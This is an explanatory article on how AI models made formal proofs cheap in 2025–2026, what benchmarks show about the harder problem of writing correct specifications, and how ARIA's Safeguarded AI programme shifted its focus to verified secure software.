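Until 2025, sceptics of a provable-safety programme could cite the difficulty of writing the proofs. AI has since removed much of that difficulty, so 2025 and 2026 are a partial test of what else makes verification hard.

Donaldson (2026) writes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the best AI models became much better at writing formal proofs in late 2025. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had never used the proof checker Lean, but with AI's help quickly completed a sizeable Lean proof of a result in theoretical computer science.

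### Why mathematics is the easy case

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, shows how little a proof in mathematics depends on anything outside it. It concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians write as ζ(s) and build from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … . It says:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

The statement takes only a few lines to write in Lean because the definitions it needs are already in a shared library. Mathematicians have agreed on the statement for more than a century. To know what a machine-checked proof of it establishes, they need to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof.

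A proof about the zeta function also doesn't rely on a world model that could be wrong, because the function is exactly as defined. A real water tank, however, can differ from an engineer's description of it.

### Proofs about software became cheap

Specialists disagree about what limited software verification before AI. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points to the effort of writing specifications. Donaldson puts more weight on the size of the proofs. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of code, but its main proofs run to about 165,000 lines, or about 19 for each line of code. When the developers added one feature, verifying the kernel again took them about a person-year.

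*VeriContest* (2026) makes it possible to compare the two explanations. It is a benchmark of about a thousand programming problems in the language Rust, and it scores the writing of programs, specifications and proofs separately. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest scores, with one attempt at each problem:

| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Write the program | 92.18% |
| Write the specification | 48.31% |
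| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.95% |
| Do all three | 5.29% |

Proof was still the hardest task in May, but that had changed by October. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, proved all 1,325 theorems needed for 1,007 problems. It took about 35 hours, and the median proof cost $1.20.

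The two results are not directly comparable. Serbanuta and colleagues work for a company that develops verification tools, and they used Lean instead of the benchmark's own verifier. They also let the AI submit each proof up to 40 times, revising it after each rejection. When they ran the original task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The model had improved, but much of its success came from repeated attempts.

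Trying again is so effective because a checker shows which proof worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 13.95%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 78% for ten attempts and 99.8% for forty. Real attempts are not independent, because a problem that is hard on one attempt is still hard on the next, but the formula shows how much a reliable checker helps. By the same formula, an AI that writes a correct specification 48.31% of the time would almost certainly produce at least one in ten attempts, but no checker can tell the user which ones are correct.

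Serbanuta and colleagues avoided this problem because they only had to translate specifications that experts had already written into another form. They leave open how well the method works on their customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

### Checking a specification

Lahiri (2026), a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Intent Formalization* that the main difficulty is now turning what a person wants into something a computer can check. Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or to drop every number that appeared twice (1, 3, 4). An AI could write a correct program and a correct proof for either reading, but only the user knows which reading is right.

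Experts also miss errors in specifications. In another of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required every shared element to be in the result.

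An automated test found the mistake. The test takes examples of correct inputs and outputs, changes the outputs, and checks whether the specification rejects the altered versions. This works well if somebody has supplied good examples and the alterations resemble mistakes that programmers make.

Another approach is to ask the user. A system called TiCoder has an AI write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then asks the user which output is right and discards the programs that gave a different one. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The programs were small, though, and if every candidate misinterprets the request in the same way, TiCoder will miss the error because it only looks for disagreements.

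### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The clearest evidence about wrong specifications comes from CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a hidden, human-written specification. An AI must write its own specification, prove that it is equivalent to the hidden one, and then write a program and prove it correct. The best systems in the original evaluation completed one problem.

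In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the CLEVER benchmark to three newer AI systems and found errors in 80 of its 161 human-written specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all the findings.

Many of the errors were slips in logic. Specifications for 15 problems used "A and B" where they should have used "if A, then B". For example, a specification might be meant to require that if a list is not empty, the program returns its largest element. Written with "and", it requires that the list is not empty and that the program returns its largest element. No program can satisfy that when the list is empty.

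People usually notice an error that makes a specification too strict, because nobody can complete the proof, but they can miss one that makes it too weak. The three systems proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed specifications. The proofs were valid, but a program could pass without matching the English description.

A proof that two specifications are equivalent is not always useful. CLEVER counts them as equivalent if every program that satisfies one also satisfies the other. Two specifications that no program can satisfy therefore count as equivalent, however different they are. Claude completed two equivalence proofs of this kind.

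The same study provides the best evidence that AI can write specifications well. Across several runs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced an acceptable specification for 159 of the 161 problems, a much better record than the people who wrote the benchmark had. The AI systems themselves judged which specifications were acceptable, although the researchers inspected Claude's work. For 13 problems, the AI and human specifications were different but reasonable readings of the same description, and even a more capable AI would have to ask someone which reading was intended.

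VERINA, a similar benchmark, has 189 tasks in Lean. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, tried four ways of having GPT-5.6 write the specifications, and Lean accepted 85% to 96% of them as well formed. The accepted specifications follow Lean's rules, but they may not express what the user wanted.

Nair and colleagues also built a specification to show how misleading a good test score can be. A specification usually has a precondition P, which describes the inputs it covers, and a postcondition Q, which describes the right output. A proof shows that

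for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, output) is true

If a specification's precondition is false for every input, the proof is easy and works for any program. One deliberately flawed specification passed every test of its postcondition but covered none of the inputs that users needed. This example shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often AI systems produce one.

Some systems prove even less than this. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method for generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, the verifier had checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether it gave the right answer. The published method did not ask the AI for postconditions, so the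 finding casts doubt on the 99.1% score more than on the AI.

Their own system requires a postcondition tied to a separate specification. Even so, 11 to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the likely cause, though errors in the tests or tools could also explain some failures. In their example of a weak specification, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 would pass, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

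A specification can also describe the right answer perfectly but leave out something the user needs. *AxDafny* (2026) reports on an AI system that produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers translated the solutions into Python and ran them, only six passed the original tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. The proofs did not cover speed, although the translation may have slowed the programs down.

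### Fixing real software

Most of these benchmarks use short, self-contained problems. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied 500 real bug reports and requests from software projects. For each one, they used the known fix to write a formal specification of the new behaviour. They then measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 could resolve the issue with different kinds of help. The ranges below cover three verification tools.

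| Help given to the AI | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Writing and proving its own specification did not help the AI. A correct specification helped a great deal, though partly because it showed the AI where to make the change.

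A panel of AI auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications Claude wrote. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering only part of the required behaviour. A bug fix often involves several functions, and a proof about one of them doesn't rule out errors in the others. Newer models may do better, and the auditors can make mistakes.

Claude was much better at describing the surrounding software. To keep the proofs manageable, it wrote assumptions about existing functions instead of verifying those functions. These assumptions are a small world model, and the auditors found them faulty in only about 2% of cases. Existing software is unusually easy to model because anyone can run it on thousands of inputs to see whether an assumption fails, which nobody can do with a city's electricity grid.

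The study also shows why verification is worth the effort. Without help, Claude wrote fixes that passed the official tests for 85.0% of the issues. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which the fixes behaved differently from the known solutions, and only 58.2% passed this check. When Claude had a correct formal specification, almost every fix that passed the tests also passed verification.

Even a proof of the right statement does not cover the tools that turn verified code into a running program. If a compiler translates the code incorrectly, the program may not behave as proved. Donaldson and colleagues found bugs in the verifier and compiler of Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. They also found faults in commercial tools that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent, including some that made a tool accept a false claim. These bugs resemble those that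 Fonseca and colleagues found outside the proved protocols in 2017. Donaldson is not sure how dangerous such bugs are in practice.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has changed its original plans for training specialised AI systems and for demonstrations in physical applications such as electricity grids.

ARIA first dropped the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple explains why the agency stopped the selection. General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's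 tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA said it had originally aimed to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than an open-ended chat service. That plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that this had turned out to be wrong. Projects from the first round could continue. One team, led by the start-up HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

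ARIA published its new thesis under Ammann's direction in May 2026. Another reason it gives for the change is that governments had become less likely to agree on requiring a gatekeeper for powerful AI. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient to AI, starting with secure software.

ARIA also writes in the thesis that, as proofs become easy to produce and AI checks more and more, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to understand and audit carefully. The programme is funding tools to help them, for example by finding unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

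ARIA is also still working on world models. Engineers now describe different kinds of system in different mathematical languages, for example differential equations for the flow of electricity, a list of states for a software controller, and probabilities for the weather. ARIA wants a common foundation that can combine all of these in one model, including cases where nobody knows the right probabilities. It compares this goal to the invention of the relational database in 1970, which gave people a standard way to store and search many kinds of data. A common foundation would let engineers write richer models, but they would still need to check those models against reality.

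The cybersecurity funding is worth £20 million, and ARIA expects to give three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The teams must prove the main security properties of their software "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". They work in eight-week stages, and a separate group attacks each verified system. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the latest applicants were due to hear the outcome on 30 November 2026.

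Donaldson is running one funded project, Keystone, with colleagues at Imperial and the Swiss university EPFL. It aims to verify the software that runs large language models for many users at once. Donaldson chose this software partly because it has an unusually clean specification. A language model calculates its next piece of text from its internal numbers and the preceding text, and the fast version of the software should give the same result as the plain mathematical definition. Keystone was just beginning when Donaldson described it in November. If it succeeds, it will show that the software runs the model correctly, but not that the model's answers are true or harmless.

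### Did the programme retreat?

The changes can look like a retreat to a field where world models are easy, because ARIA cancelled the funding round for physical systems and kept the one where engineers mostly have to model other software. In its thesis, ARIA predicts that physical applications will follow as the tools mature. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, it suggests that researchers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct. That is a much weaker goal, since a consistent model can still be wrong.

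ARIA's stated reasons explain the order of events better. It stopped the machine-learning work because AI had advanced too quickly, and it did not cite any failed attempt to model a physical system. Dalrymple said that faster AI progress made it urgent to have an effect soon, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. AI was also making cyberattacks easier. With the programme due to end in 2027, ARIA had good reasons to choose secure software even if physical modelling was going well.

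But quick feedback and easy world models are closely connected. A security team can build a component, let others attack it and correct its assumptions within weeks, while a team modelling an electricity grid might wait years for a storm that shows what the model left out. ARIA's move is therefore only weak evidence that physical systems are too hard to model, but it suggests that such models are slow to test. The move also means the programme will probably produce less evidence about them by the end of 2027 than first planned.
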